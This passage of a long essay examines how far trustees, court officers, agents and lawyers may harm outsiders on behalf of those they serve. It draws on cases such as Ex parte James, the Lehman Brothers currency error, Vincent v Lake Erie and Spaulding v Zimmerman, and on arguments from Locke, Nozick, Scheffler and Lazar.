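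Green held that trustees have discretion and should weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious the financial loss would be. An outright ban would have been unworkable, partly because companies did not yet report all their emissions, so a trustee might break the rule without knowing it. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* reports that the court confirmed the two charities could adopt the policy even though it might reduce their returns. It also finds that the decision gives charity trustees wider discretion than lawyers had thought they had.

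Even so, these trustees could accept lower returns because climate change threatened their charities' purposes. A charity for retired donkeys would find it harder to justify the same policy, even though the emissions would harm the same people. Green also warned trustees to be careful about making decisions on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree about morality.

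English law gives charity trustees one way to act on conscience alone. Suppose a badly drafted will leaves a charity far more than the dead man intended and his sister almost nothing. If the trustees feel morally obliged to pay her something, the Charities Act 2011 allows them to do so, but only with approval from the Charity Commission, the Attorney General or the High Court.

Pension trustees now have some freedom too, though less. Green cites a Law Commission test that two Supreme Court judges approved in 2020. Trustees may take non-financial considerations into account if doing so poses no significant risk of financial detriment and they have good reason to think that the scheme's members would support the decision.

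### Officers of the court

When someone goes bankrupt in England, a *trustee in bankruptcy* collects their property and shares it out among their creditors. In *Ex parte James* (1874), someone had paid the trustee money because of a mistake about the law. At the time, the payer had no legal right to get it back. If the trustee's only task had been to do the best he lawfully could for the creditors, he would have kept the money.

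The Court of Appeal told him to return it. Lord Justice James reasoned that a trustee in bankruptcy is an officer of the court, and the court "ought to be as honest as other people". Later judges applied the rule in similar cases. In 1907, for example, a wife had paid the premiums on her bankrupt husband's life insurance, and the trustee proposed to keep the surplus for the creditors. The judges expected an officer of the court to be even more straightforward than an ordinary person.

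These officers resemble the trustees in the land sale. They hold money for other people, and whatever they give up on grounds of fairness reduces what those people receive. Megarry supported his remark about dishonour with a 1974 judgment stating that an official receiver, a public official who deals with insolvent estates, "cannot make moral gestures". But an official receiver is also an officer of the court, so that statement seems to need an exception for *Ex parte James*.

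### A bond in the wrong currency

The rule's most important modern test came from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Its British and Australian companies had traded heavily with each other, and each owed the other money. The administrators who managed the British company were officers of the court. In 2013 they drew up a spreadsheet to work out the balance.

According to the trial judgment in *Lehman Brothers Australia Ltd v Lomas & Ors* (Hildyard, 2018), the Australian company had a claim worth £28,881,600 and the British company had claims worth £5,526,092, which left £23,355,508 for the Australian company. In March 2014 the two sides signed a deed that fixed this amount and released all other claims between them. The administrators paid it in full the next month.

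But the spreadsheet mistakenly recorded one bond as worth 4,891,381 Australian dollars rather than euros. With the right currency, the Australian company would have been due £25,028,091, about £1.67 million more. Neither side noticed. A prospective buyer of the company's remaining claims spotted the error in August 2016, more than two years after the deed.

The administrators agreed that it was a mistake but refused to correct it. They had signed more than 2,300 such deeds with creditors and wanted all of them to be final. One administrator's representative said they would not amend a claim for such an error, whichever side it favoured. The Australian company accepted that the deed was binding as a contract but argued that officers of the court should not take advantage of it.

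Hildyard ruled for the administrators. He thought that the officers' conduct had to be unconscionable, not merely unfair, and that relying on an ordinary contract would rarely be unconscionable (Lewison 2020, *Lehman Brothers Australia Ltd (in liquidation) v MacNamara & Ors*). Lewison, a barrister, comments that on this reading every future claim under the rule might fail.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2020. Lord Justice David Richards reviewed the cases since 1874 and found that unfairness had been part of the test from early on. The court must not let its officers do what would be clearly wrong for the court itself to do, judged by the standards of a right-thinking person today. The test is objective, so the administrators could fail it without being dishonest. The contract counted against the Australian company but was not decisive.

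The administrators argued that reopening a deed would defeat its purpose. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the court accepted that parties should not be able to renegotiate such deals. But the Australian company wanted only to correct a clerical error for which both sides were equally responsible, so the administrators could not keep the advantage.

The decision shows that when a court officer acts fairly, the people the officer serves can lose a substantial sum. It is a less clear example of protecting outsiders, because the Australian company that had bargained against the administrators was also one of the creditors for whom they were running the estate. The company's liquidators also believed they could have asked a court to correct the deed under ordinary contract law, although they did not, and the trial went ahead on the assumption that this remedy was unavailable.

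Lewison expects the rule to have little scope in future, because the ordinary law now remedies many mistakes that it did not cover in 1874. Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm that acted for the Australian company, thinks the case has had a larger effect. Its *Fair's fair but is it really* describes significant repercussions for people who manage insolvencies and notes that courts in Australia, Singapore and Bermuda may be persuaded by the decision.

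### What decides between the two standards

Why must a trustee in bankruptcy return money that the law allows him to keep, when a family trustee may have to break her word to gain £358 for the beneficiaries?

Wynn-Parry's reason, that trustees are dealing with other people's money, cannot explain the difference, because the administrators of Lehman Brothers were dealing with other people's money too. The difference also does not depend on how badly the outsider fares. A disappointed buyer of land may well suffer more than a company that receives £23.4 million instead of £25 million.

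The judges' explanation is that the two kinds of trustee act on behalf of different people. A court officer uses powers the court gave him, so what he does with them is in a sense done by the court. A family trustee gets her powers from a private person, and the court enforces the terms of the trust, so people don't see a hard bargain she drives as the state's conduct.

In 1988 the House of Lords extended the higher standard beyond insolvency. A property company, Chetnik Developments, had paid local property taxes it did not owe to the London borough of Tower Hamlets, which had discretion to refund them. *Principle in ex parte James*, by the barrister Goudie (2020), reports that the judges endorsed the principle that public bodies must act in a "high-minded" way, and held that no discretion in public law is unlimited. Keeping such money might save a council's other taxpayers some expense,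 but this does not entitle the council to behave as a private creditor might. The decision does not settle whether governments are trustees in any fuller sense.

This explanation is not entirely satisfying. When a beneficiary sues a trustee for keeping a promise to a buyer, a court has to decide whether the trustee should have broken it. It may seem odd to penalise the trustee for refusing to break a promise that the court itself would be ashamed to break. Courts do regularly enforce hard bargains between private people without endorsing them, as a defender of the present law can reply, but most of those people chose to drive the bargain, whereas this trustee would rather not.

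The source of a trustee's power therefore explains which legal standard applies, but it does not show that the lower standard is morally right. People who think a promise binds whoever makes it will say that the family trustee should keep hers, and that beneficiaries are entitled only to what an honourable person could obtain for them. Anyone who agrees with Megarry will answer that the beneficiaries never made the promise and should not lose money because of it.

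### Asking a court for directions

A trustee who doubts whether she may do something can ask a court. English judges sort such applications into four kinds, following the case *Public Trustee v Cooper*. In the first, the trustee is unsure what her powers are. In the second, she knows she has the power but wants the court's approval because the decision is momentous. In the third, she is unable to decide, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, and asks the court to choose for her. In the fourth, she has already acted and faces a challenge.

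The environmental charities made an application of the second kind, which lawyers call asking for a *blessing*. Green quotes a Guernsey judge's explanation of it. The court checks that the trustees have the power to make the decision, are acting honestly, have considered what is relevant and nothing else, and have not reached a decision that no reasonable trustees could reach. It does not ask what it would have done in their place. If the decision passes these checks, nobody with an interest in the trust can later challenge it, and the trustees can pay the costs of carrying it out from the trust's property.

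To get this protection, trustees must make full and frank disclosure and bear the burden of proof, according to the summary of a 2014 appeal in Law Journals' *Cotton & anr v Earl of Cardigan & ors*. A court left in doubt should withhold its approval. The Charity Commission and the Attorney General similarly opposed an immediate blessing for the environmental charities because they thought the evidence did not yet justify one.

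Trustees can also ask the court for directions before they bring or defend a lawsuit. Pollard notes that trustees can recover only legal costs they incurred properly, and that a trustee who litigates for her own benefit may fail this test. Getting the court's approval in advance removes most of the risk that she will have to pay the costs herself.

A court's blessing protects trustees only against people with an interest in the trust. If the trustees drive across a neighbour's field with that blessing, the neighbour can still sue.

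It also does little to help a private trustee who simply wants to keep her word to a buyer, because she would have to show that the lower price was good for the beneficiaries. If the beneficiaries are all adults capable of deciding, she can ask them to agree to the sale. Otherwise, she could sell to the first buyer and pay the £358 difference into the trust herself. The beneficiaries would then lose nothing and, like the owner whom Wynn-Parry praised, she would be keeping a promise at her own expense.

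## Losses that a fiduciary may lawfully cause

The law lets fiduciaries leave outsiders worse off, provided they do not wrong them. If the trustees in the 1950 land case had taken the higher offer, the first buyer could not have sued anyone for her loss, and fiduciaries routinely cause losses like hers.

A fiduciary may lawfully cause three kinds of loss. The first wrongs nobody. Causing the second would normally be a tort, but the fiduciary's role excuses it. The third is allowed in an emergency, provided somebody pays for the damage.

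### Losses that wrong nobody

Lawyers call a loss of this kind, like that of the family outbid for a house, *damnum absque injuria*. Someone who opens a burger stand beside an existing one may take so many customers that the older stand closes, and its owner has no claim. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. gave the example of a tall building that cuts off a neighbour's light. (English law is kinder to the neighbour if light has reached the window for twenty years.)

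A fiduciary may compete as hard as someone acting for himself, but no harder. A trustee who runs a burger stand for two orphans can cut her prices and open earlier to draw customers from a rival, but she can't lie about rats in the rival's kitchen, however badly the orphans need the money. Hard bargaining is also lawful, because the other side has no right to a good price, just as a rival has no right to keep its customers.

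Competitors have less freedom to win customers who already have a contract with a rival. In 1941 the Supreme Court of California held that a business may lure away a rival's customers if they have no such contract, but may not induce them to break one merely for its own gain. The judges thought stable contracts mattered more than free competition.

Until recently, American courts often used a seven-factor test to decide whether someone had interfered improperly with a contract. The American Law Institute has tried to make the rule more definite. Under a draft reproduced by The ALI Adviser, intentional interference is wrongful only if the person meant to take the contract's benefits, committed an independent and intentional legal wrong, or acted solely to injure the other side. The drafters did not expect the new wording to change many results.

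### Losses that the fiduciary's role excuses

A lawyer whose client has signed a ruinous contract ought to be able to tell him that he would do better to break it and pay damages. A rule against ever encouraging a breach of contract would forbid that advice.

Under an American Law Institute exception, a person "charged with responsibility for the welfare of another" may cause the other not to perform a contract, provided that the person acts to protect the other's welfare and does not use improper means. Hamilton (1964) quotes the exception's original wording in *Calbom v. Knudtzon*, a Supreme Court of Washington judgment. Section 770 of the second Restatement of Torts keeps both conditions.

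Chester Davis, who was the billionaire Howard Hughes's lawyer and a director of one of his companies, tested the limits of this protection. Los Angeles Airways claimed that Hughes's companies had orally agreed to take over all its assets and liabilities, and had backed out because of Davis. The airline alleged that Davis wanted it to go bankrupt so that Hughes could buy its assets cheaply, and that he also wanted to undermine a rival in Hughes's organisation. Davis denied advising a breach, but accepted for the sake of argument that there had been an agreement and that his advice had ended it.

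In *Los Angeles Airways, Inc. v. Davis*, Reinhardt (1982) ruled for Davis even accepting the airline's account of his motives. A cheap purchase would have benefited Hughes, and Davis needed only to have acted partly to secure that benefit. Reinhardt reasoned that advisers nearly always hope to gain their client's confidence, so a rule that required pure motives would protect hardly any of them. No California court had yet ruled on mixed motives, so Reinhardt, a federal judge, was predicting what the state's courts would decide.

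Davis would have lost the protection if he had acted only for himself. Reinhardt contrasted him with the directors and lawyer of a California hospital, who allegedly made the hospital stop leasing equipment from one firm so that their own firm could get the business.

The accountants in *Calbom* also lost. After a building contractor died in May 1958, his widow asked a lawyer, Harry Calbom, to handle the estate. A week later, while Calbom was away, she mentioned him to her accountant, who shook his head and recommended other lawyers. When Calbom returned and asked for a meeting, the accountant told his son that they would give Calbom "a line of hot air". They then told Calbom that they hired and fired their clients' lawyers.

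The widow could change lawyers whenever she liked, so she may not have broken a contract. The accountants still had to pay Calbom the fee he would have earned, less $1,000. Hamilton held that the exception does not cover officious or self-serving interference, and that the accountants had not proved they were entitled to it.

English law protects agents through a rule that began with a 1920 case about a theatre ticket. A Mr Said had quarrelled with the managers of a theatre and knew they would not sell him a seat for a first night, so he got a friend to buy one. The managing director, Sir Alfred Butt, had him turned away. Said sued Butt personally for causing the theatre company to break its contract, and lost because the company had made a contract only with the friend.

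In *Said v Butt*, Mr Justice McCardie added that Butt would not have been liable even if there had been a contract with Said. An employee who causes his employer to break a contract does not commit a tort against the other party if he acts in good faith and within his authority. The remark was unnecessary to the decision, but courts in England, Australia, Canada and Singapore have followed it.

The other party to the contract can still sue the employer for the breach, so the rule matters most to outsiders when the employer has no money and the agent does.

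McCardie relied on the old fiction that an agent has no separate identity. If an employee is legally the same person as his employer, he can't be liable for inducing the employer to break a contract, because nobody can be liable for inducing himself. In a 2024 trade-mark case, the UK Supreme Court rejected this reasoning but kept the rule. It explained that people who contract with a company normally accept that only the company will answer for a breach, and that anyone who wants more security can ask for a director's personal guarantee. A cyclist hit by a delivery van has not accepted that only the driver's employer will be liable, so the court's explanation doesn't protect the driver.

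The Singapore Court of Appeal (2018) still accepts something close to McCardie's reason, and adds that a company is sometimes better off breaking a contract and paying damages, which a director might refuse to order if he feared losing his own savings. This second reason would justify too much on its own, since the same fear might stop a director from ordering a profitable trespass. The British explanation fits the limits of the rule better.

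In Singapore, a director keeps the protection unless he breaches a duty to his own company. He keeps it even if he wants to hurt the other party, as long as he is also acting in the company's best interests. The Singapore court requires the other party to prove that breach, whereas in Washington the accountants had to prove their own excuse.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reaches the same result for a different reason. It rejected an employee's claim that her supervisor had interfered with her job, because the tort requires interference by a third party to the employment relationship, and a supervisor acting within the scope of her own employment was not a third party.

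An agent still may not interfere freely with other people's contracts. In Ontario, a company's director and senior staff persuaded a competitor's employees to help them win a contract to maintain prison security systems. The competitor sued the director and senior staff for inducing its employees to breach their duties. The court refused to apply *Said v Butt*, partly because the employees owed those duties to the competitor and the duties were unrelated to any contract of the director's own company.

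### Losses that somebody has to pay for

On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of fifty miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug but could not get one. They kept the ship tied up, replacing any line that broke or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, and a jury put the damage at $500.

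In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown good judgment in staying at the dock, because leaving would have been highly imprudent. But the shipowner had to pay the $500 because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The court added that if the crew had taken a valuable cable from the dock to moor the ship, the cable's owner could have recovered its value, however justified the crew were in taking it. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

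Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis thought the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it takes the risk of storms. He also objected that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have escaped liability if the crew had used the stronger lines from the start. That is a fair criticism of the weight the majority put on the new lines, but a crew that chooses to stay when it could cast off is using the dock to save the ship, whatever the strength of its lines.

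The dock's owners could not have solved the problem by cutting the ship loose. In 1904 the Ploof family tied their boat to a private dock on Lake Champlain to escape a storm, and the owner's caretaker untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family, and Vermont courts later awarded Sylvester Ploof $650 against the dock's owner.

The law allowed the owner of the *Reynolds* to cause the damage, provided it paid for it, because the crew had no safe alternative. The builder who sent a driver across her neighbour's field had no such permission, since she could have used the road.

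The shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock even though the crew did nothing wrong. An economic commentary, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, sets aside fault and argues that the shipowner should pay because the crew could weigh the ship against the dock better than the dock's owners could. If the captain knows that his employer will pay, he has a reason to keep the ship tied to the dock only if saving it is worth the damage. Another argument is that it is fair for the shipowner to pay because the shipowner got the benefit.

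People who destroy property in an emergency don't always have to compensate its owner. In an old English case, a storm threatened a ferry carrying forty-seven passengers, and one of them threw cargo overboard to save the ferry, including a casket containing £113 that belonged to a man named Mouse. Mouse sued the passenger and lost, because anyone may destroy property in such an emergency to save lives. English courts have not clearly adopted the Minnesota rule requiring compensation from people who save only their own property.

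A captain is the shipowner's agent, so *Vincent* allows a fiduciary some use of outsiders' property in an emergency. Presumably, a trustee in Minnesota could likewise move the trust's cattle into a neighbour's barn during a flood, but the neighbour could claim for the damage. Because the trustee would have incurred that liability properly, the money should come from the trust.

### Which privileges an agent can use

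Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Agency, an agent may do what would otherwise be a tort if the principal is privileged to have an agent do it and has authorized the agent to do it.

Defence of property usually passes this test. A shopkeeper who may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser can hire a guard to do it, but the guard may use no more force than the shopkeeper could. The same limit applied to the caretaker on Lake Champlain. In fine weather his employer could have sent him to untie a stranger's boat, but the employer had no right to cast the Ploofs adrift during the storm, so he could not authorize the caretaker to do it.

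The right to defend a person depends less on agency, since the law now generally allows anyone to defend a stranger. A bodyguard may therefore protect her employer much as a passer-by could. American states have disagreed about defenders who make mistakes. Suppose the bodyguard knocks down a man who seems to be attacking her employer but is a plain-clothes police officer making a lawful arrest. Some courts have excused such a mistake if it was reasonable. Others have allowed the defender only as much force as the employer was entitled to use, which in this case might be none.

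Other privileges are personal. If a neighbour tells a landowner that she may swim in his pond, she can't send her broker to swim there instead, because the neighbour gave permission only to her. But if she has a right of way across the neighbour's field, and its terms also cover her visitors and workers, she can send the broker across.

An agent also does not share a principal's *immunity*, a protection from being sued that depends on who the person is. For example, American wives once could not sue their husbands in tort, but a wife could sue her husband's chauffeur if he carelessly injured her while driving on her husband's business.

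An agent may also have a privilege that the principal lacks. Davis could advise Hughes's companies to break a contract without being liable to the airline, but if there was a contract, the companies had no privilege to break it.

### Selling a house with a wet cellar

Suppose an agent is selling a house to a couple who want to move quickly because their baby is due next month. He guesses that they would pay $420,000, though other buyers value the house at $400,000. He may hold out for the higher price, which costs the couple $20,000 but wrongs nobody.

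An agent negotiating a sale might tell buyers that the owner won't accept less than $420,000, though he knows she would. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers ordinarily treat a remark like this as part of bargaining, not as a statement of fact. But if he invents a rival bidder, he may well be committing fraud.

Perhaps the owner has already signed a contract to sell the house to someone else for $400,000. If the agent honestly advises her that she would do better to break it, *Said v Butt* and similar American rules should protect him from the first buyer. They don't protect the owner, who may have to pay damages and, because courts often order people to complete a sale of land, may also have to hand over the house. The advice could therefore be bad for her even if it is lawful.

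If the river rises one night and the agent can't reach the neighbours, he could use their spare sandbags to keep the water out. On the reasoning in *Vincent*, the owner of the house would have to pay for any sandbags the agent ruined.

The agent has said nothing so far about the cellar, and whether he can keep quiet depends on where the house is. Under the traditional rule in England and America, buyers had to look out for themselves. In 1942 the highest court of Massachusetts applied that rule to a bank that had sold a house full of termites without mentioning them. Many American states now require sellers to disclose serious hidden defects that they know about, and California requires the seller's agent to inspect the house visually and report what he finds. In England a private seller can still mostly stay silent, but his estate agent may have to speak, because consumer law forbids estate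 agents to leave out important information.

Even under the traditional rule, the agent could not hide the problem. Painting over the tidemark on the cellar wall would deceive the couple as much as telling them the cellar was dry.

Finally, suppose the couple ask about the cellar and the agent lies, telling them it has never flooded. They buy the house, and in April they have to spend $30,000 on pumps and drains. The agent is liable for fraud wherever the house is, like the broker who lied about the well, and his role as an agent does not excuse him. In 2002 the House of Lords held a company director personally liable for lies he had told a bank to get the company paid.

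If the owner had instead assured the agent that the cellar was dry, and the agent had carelessly repeated this without checking, the couple could usually recover from the agent in England only if he had taken personal responsibility for the statement. An agent speaking for someone else normally does not do that, so they would have to sue the owner.

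## Whether acting for someone else creates new moral permissions

In law, a shopkeeper's guard has no greater right to use force than the shopkeeper. There is an old argument in political philosophy for a similar limit in morality. If it succeeds, people who act for others cannot use their role to excuse what they do to outsiders, unless the people they act for would have been permitted to do the same.

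### The no-greater-authority argument

A representative's authority comes from the people she represents, and nobody can transfer a right he does not have. A representative may therefore do to third parties only what the people she represents had a right to do themselves.

The classic source for the second premise is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he wrote that "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". Locke argued that people without a government have no right to kill or rob one another at will, so they cannot give that right to the legislature they set up.

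Locke was mainly concerned with rulers who mistreat their own subjects. He pointed out that a general may hang a soldier for disobeying even the most desperate order, but may not take a farthing of the soldier's money. The general has his power to preserve the army and the country, which has nothing to do with the soldier's savings. But Locke's premise also protects outsiders, because it rules out arbitrary power over anyone's life or property.

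In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick holds that the limits on what people may do to one another also limit what they may do through a state. He imagines people without a government who join associations for protection. Each association has only the rights its members transferred to it, and gains no new ones by growing large or powerful.

Even if both premises are true, a representative may have rights of her own. Suppose a man has promised his neighbour never to complain about her piano practice. He can't get round the promise by having his sister complain on his behalf. But if his sister lives with him, she may complain for herself, because she made no such promise.

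The argument also does not settle how much the people represented may do themselves. If a woman may push a stranger aside to escape a fire, the argument does not rule out her bodyguard doing it for her.

### Courts, armies and sea walls

A judge's authority to send a burglar to prison may come from the court system, which keeps people safer than they would be if they punished one another. Locke's explanation seems less natural. He believed that everyone has a natural right to punish wrongdoers and passes it to the government, so the judge would be using a right that the townspeople lent her.

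Adversarial trials, in which each side presents its own case and a judge or jury decides, raise the same doubt about the first premise. It would be cruel to spend an hour at a party questioning a nervous woman about her eyesight to make her look unreliable. A defence lawyer may do the same to a witness in court, even if he suspects that her testimony is accurate. The usual justification is that this questioning tests the evidence and that everyone benefits from such trials, including the witness if anyone ever accuses her of a crime.

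*Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (Renzo 2018) defends a similar view of soldiers, arguing that when a legitimate state acts in good faith and orders them to fight, they acquire a *pro tanto* duty to obey, one that other considerations can outweigh. Renzo's opponents think soldiers should refuse whenever they lack reason to believe the war is just. If Renzo is right, such an order gives a soldier a reason to fight that her neighbour does not have, but that reason may still be too weak to justify killing someone in another country.

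The second premise is also questionable, because groups might have rights that none of their members has. Some apparent examples are easy to explain. If one man owns a piano and another owns a van, they may drive the piano across town together, though neither has the right to do so alone. Nozick accepts cases like this because the pair's right is just the sum of what each of them may do.

Suppose instead that a hundred households burn leaves on the same evening. No single fire would hurt anyone, but their combined smoke puts a boy with asthma in hospital. A town council could draw lots to decide who may light a fire, but it is hard to say which resident had the right to do that before the council existed. Nozick discusses a similar problem about people who punish others privately. He thinks their neighbours may forbid a dangerous total amount of private punishment, but that nobody has the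 right to choose who must stop.

Nozick also considers the *principle of fairness*, which the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls proposed. Under this principle, people who restrict their own liberty for the sake of a fair joint project have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. Nozick recognises that such a right would be a plausible counterexample to his view that groups gain no new rights.

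Nozick replies with a story in which the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a loudspeaker system and assign each resident one day a year to play records and tell stories on it. You have enjoyed listening for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day, since you might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the duty. His argument is convincing for loudspeakers but less so for a sea wall that keeps everyone in the neighbourhood from drowning, where a resident who refuses to pay is taking advantage of the rest.

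Locke's own theory seems to require a right of this kind. He wrote that a government may tax a man only with his own consent, but explained that this meant the consent of the majority. A man who voted against the tax has not consented to it in any ordinary sense.

Neither reply does much to justify a representative in harming outsiders. The witness benefits from the courts, and the residents benefit from the wall. But if the residents run out of stone, the money they owe one another gives them no right to take stone from the next village, which gets nothing from the wall and never agreed to help.

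### A permission to favour oneself

Under the no-greater-authority argument, a representative has at most as much moral freedom as the people she represents. She might have less if some of their permissions are personal and don't pass to her, like the invitation to swim in the neighbour's pond. The permission to put oneself first may be one of these.

Some moral theories require people to always do whatever has the best results overall, counting everyone's interests equally. Samuel Scheffler thought this too demanding. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he proposed an *agent-centred prerogative*, which lets an agent (here meaning whoever is acting) give extra weight to her own concerns.

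Suppose a hearing aid would do a retired teacher 10 units of good, while a charity could use the same money to do strangers 60 units of good. If she buys the hearing aid, the result is 50 units worse than it could have been. If she gives the money away, she loses 10. Scheffler's prerogative permits the purchase as long as 50 is no more than *M* times her loss of 10. If *M* is 6, the limit is 60, so she may buy the hearing aid. If the charity could do 100 units of good, the difference would be 90, which exceeds the limit, and she would have to give the money away.

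Suppose the teacher is in hospital and asks her nephew to order the hearing aid. He loses nothing wherever the money goes, so multiplying his loss by six still gives zero. If Scheffler's formula applied to him directly, he would have to send her money to the charity, which can't be right. Perhaps he inherits her permission because he is only carrying out a choice she was entitled to make. Or perhaps the reason he may not give the money away is simply that it is hers.

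A case that doesn't involve property is useful here. A father on a beach sees his daughter drowning in one direction and two other children drowning in the other. Most people would let him save his daughter if he could swim, but he can't, so he begs the only swimmer on the beach, who knows none of the children, to save his daughter first. Many people would say she should save the other two. Their answer might change if he had hired her that morning to watch his daughter, since she would then have her own duty to the girl. A request alone does not seem to give her the father's moral permission to favor his daughter.

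The prerogative is also optional. The teacher may buy the hearing aid, but she may instead give the money to strangers, as some people would. Her nephew knows which she chose, whereas a trustee for a small child or for people not yet born has no such choice to carry out. The trustee can say that her beneficiaries would have been entitled to put themselves first, but not that they decided to.

It is also doubtful that the prerogative permits anyone to inflict harm. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that if people may keep $10,000 when giving it away would save a stranger's life, Scheffler's formula also seems to let them kill a stranger to get $10,000. In each case a person is $10,000 better off and a stranger dies. A defender of the prerogative can avoid this result by restricting it to refusing help. An agent who inherited it could then refuse to help outsiders for the principal's sake but could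 not injure them.

### Lazar on authorization in war

Soldiers injure outsiders, and even a just war usually kills some civilians. Traditional theories of just war allow only a legitimate authority to wage war. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate authority and the ethics of war*, says this requirement can seem mysterious because it has no clear counterpart in ordinary dealings between people. The philosopher Seth Lazar has tried to explain it by arguing that people can authorize others to act on their reasons.

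Lazar's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013) starts from duties to protect family and friends, which he thinks can justify more than self-interest can. Suppose a meteor is about to kill five people, and a woman can divert it so that it kills one man instead. Lazar assumes that she may, so saving the five matters more than not killing the man. She may also save her daughter rather than five strangers. If her duty to her daughter matters more than saving the five, it also matters more than not killing the man, and she may kill him in the course of saving her daughter.

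This reasoning can go wrong when the woman's own life is at stake. She may save herself from a meteor and leave ten strangers to die. She may also divert two meteors from those ten people onto two others. Yet Lazar agrees that she may not divert a meteor from herself onto two people. He explains that she need not die for the ten because a moral requirement to do so would make her a means of saving them. This limits her duty to help others but does not weaken her duty not to kill.

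He thinks the daughter's case is different because the mother has a duty to protect her, not just permission to. He admits that this may not convince people who think the mother has only a permission.

Philosophers call the mother's special reason to save her daughter *agent-relative*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, Lazar gives the example of his son drowning. Everyone has a reason to save the boy, but Lazar has an especially strong one. This is a problem for his account of war, since most soldiers are not defending their own children.

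Lazar therefore imagines a village of a hundred families with no government. Raiders attack on horseback, each with an innocent person tied to his horse as a shield. The villagers defend their families, although this puts the captives at risk. They then appoint their best fighters as a militia, and the raiders return. Lazar argues that whatever justified the families' defence the first time should justify the militia's now. If you authorize someone to act for you and she agrees, she gains the permission you would have had. In the same way, a bailiff can collect a debt that he would otherwise have no right to collect.

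Lazar argues that only some agent-relative reasons require the person who has them to act himself. A father should look after his son and not just arrange for someone else to do it, but when the boy's life is in danger, what matters is that somebody protects him. Lazar is answering the objection that agent-relative reasons belong to particular people, so his duty to protect his wife gives nobody else a reason to protect her.

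The village example supports Lazar's view better than the bailiff example does, because the bailiff takes only what the debtor already owes the creditor, whereas the captives owe the villagers nothing. But the captives face no new kind of danger from the militia, because the villagers were already entitled to put them at risk, and the militia only gains that same permission. To that extent, Lazar's view fits the no-greater-authority argument.

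Lazar also argues that these duties do not permit soldiers to use other people's deaths as a means to victory when the harms on each side are roughly equal, and that soldiers should still not attack civilians deliberately. He discusses a German police battalion whose members reported strong loyalty to one another and murdered Polish Jews during the Second World War. Their victims were unarmed and did not threaten them, so their loyalty did not justify the murders.

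Lazar permits governments more in his later work on authorization. *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016) concludes that some wars may be proportionate if democracies fight them and disproportionate if other states do, because democracies are better able to get their people's authorization. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, Lazar adds that citizens have interests in voting and governing themselves, and that a government may count these in favour of fighting only if the citizens have authorized it to defend them.

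This is harder to reconcile with the no-greater-authority argument. No citizen may kill an innocent foreigner to keep her own vote. If a government may fight a war that will kill some innocent foreigners, partly because it protects the votes of forty million people, then it may do for all of them together what it may not do for any one of them. Many small interests may add up to a large one, but the foreigners could reasonably ask why more support for the war among its beneficiaries should make their deaths easier to justify.

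### Silence about an aneurysm

Lawyers are a hard case because many of them think their role does change what they may do to outsiders. *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* (Wu, 2025) describes what philosophers call the *standard conception*, on which a lawyer takes her client's side, stays neutral about the client's aims and is not responsible for the morality of those aims.

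On 24 August 1956, two cars collided at a country crossroads in Brandon, Minnesota, killing two people and seriously injuring nine others. John Zimmerman, aged nineteen, was driving David Spaulding home in one of the cars. David, aged twenty, worked for the Zimmerman family's road-building business. David had concussion, broken collarbones and a crushed chest, and his father sued on his behalf.

The defence lawyers had a neurologist examine David. The neurologist found an *aneurysm*, a bulge in the main artery from the heart, which David's three doctors had missed and which might burst and kill him. The neurologist reported this to Zimmerman's lawyers on 26 February 1957, and the other driver's lawyers also learned of it. A week later the two sides settled David's claim for $6,500. The defence lawyers did not mention the aneurysm, and David thought he was recovering.

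He found out almost two years later, when the army reserve required him to have a check-up. Surgeons repaired the artery, but he was left with severe and permanent speech loss, probably because of the treatment.

A trial judge cancelled the settlement, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld that decision in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962). Justice Gallagher, writing for the court, did not find that the lawyers had a duty to David to tell him about the aneurysm, and thought that perhaps no rule of law or professional ethics had required them to. But David had been a minor, so a court had to approve the settlement, and the lawyers had let the judge approve it without telling him about the aneurysm.

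Cramton and Knowles (1998), in *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions*, note that David turned twenty-one sixteen days after the approval. If he had already been an adult, the settlement would have stood. They compare the judges' attitude toward the lawyers' silence with the advice that it can be cheaper to break a contract and pay for the breach. David received a larger settlement after the cancellation, but no settlement could have made up for his death if the aneurysm had killed him first.

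Cramton and Knowles, who interviewed some of the people involved, found that the lawyers never told the individual defendants about the aneurysm, so nobody had asked John Zimmerman what he wanted. They also found that the lawyers probably decided to keep quiet on their own. The insurers had chosen and paid those lawyers, and would have had to pay more if David had known about the aneurysm. Zimmerman himself probably had little to lose from disclosure, since neither family seems to have expected the other to pay anything beyond its insurance.

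On the no-greater-authority argument, the lawyers could rely on Zimmerman's rights only if it would have been permissible for him to stay silent himself. Most people would say that a driver who learns that his injured passenger might die at any moment ought to tell the passenger. Lazar's account doesn't help the lawyers either. Zimmerman had authorized them to defend him against a claim for money, but he didn't know that David's life was in danger, so he could hardly have authorized them to hide it.

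### Whether their role excused the lawyers

Charles Fried's "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976) defends loyal service to unattractive clients. Fried claims that we may "reserve a portion of our concern and bestow it where we will" (quoted in Kennedy 2025), so we may care more about our friends than about strangers. He thinks a lawyer may treat a client as a friend for a special purpose. The lawyer is then using her own freedom to favour someone, so the client's prerogative doesn't have to transfer to her.

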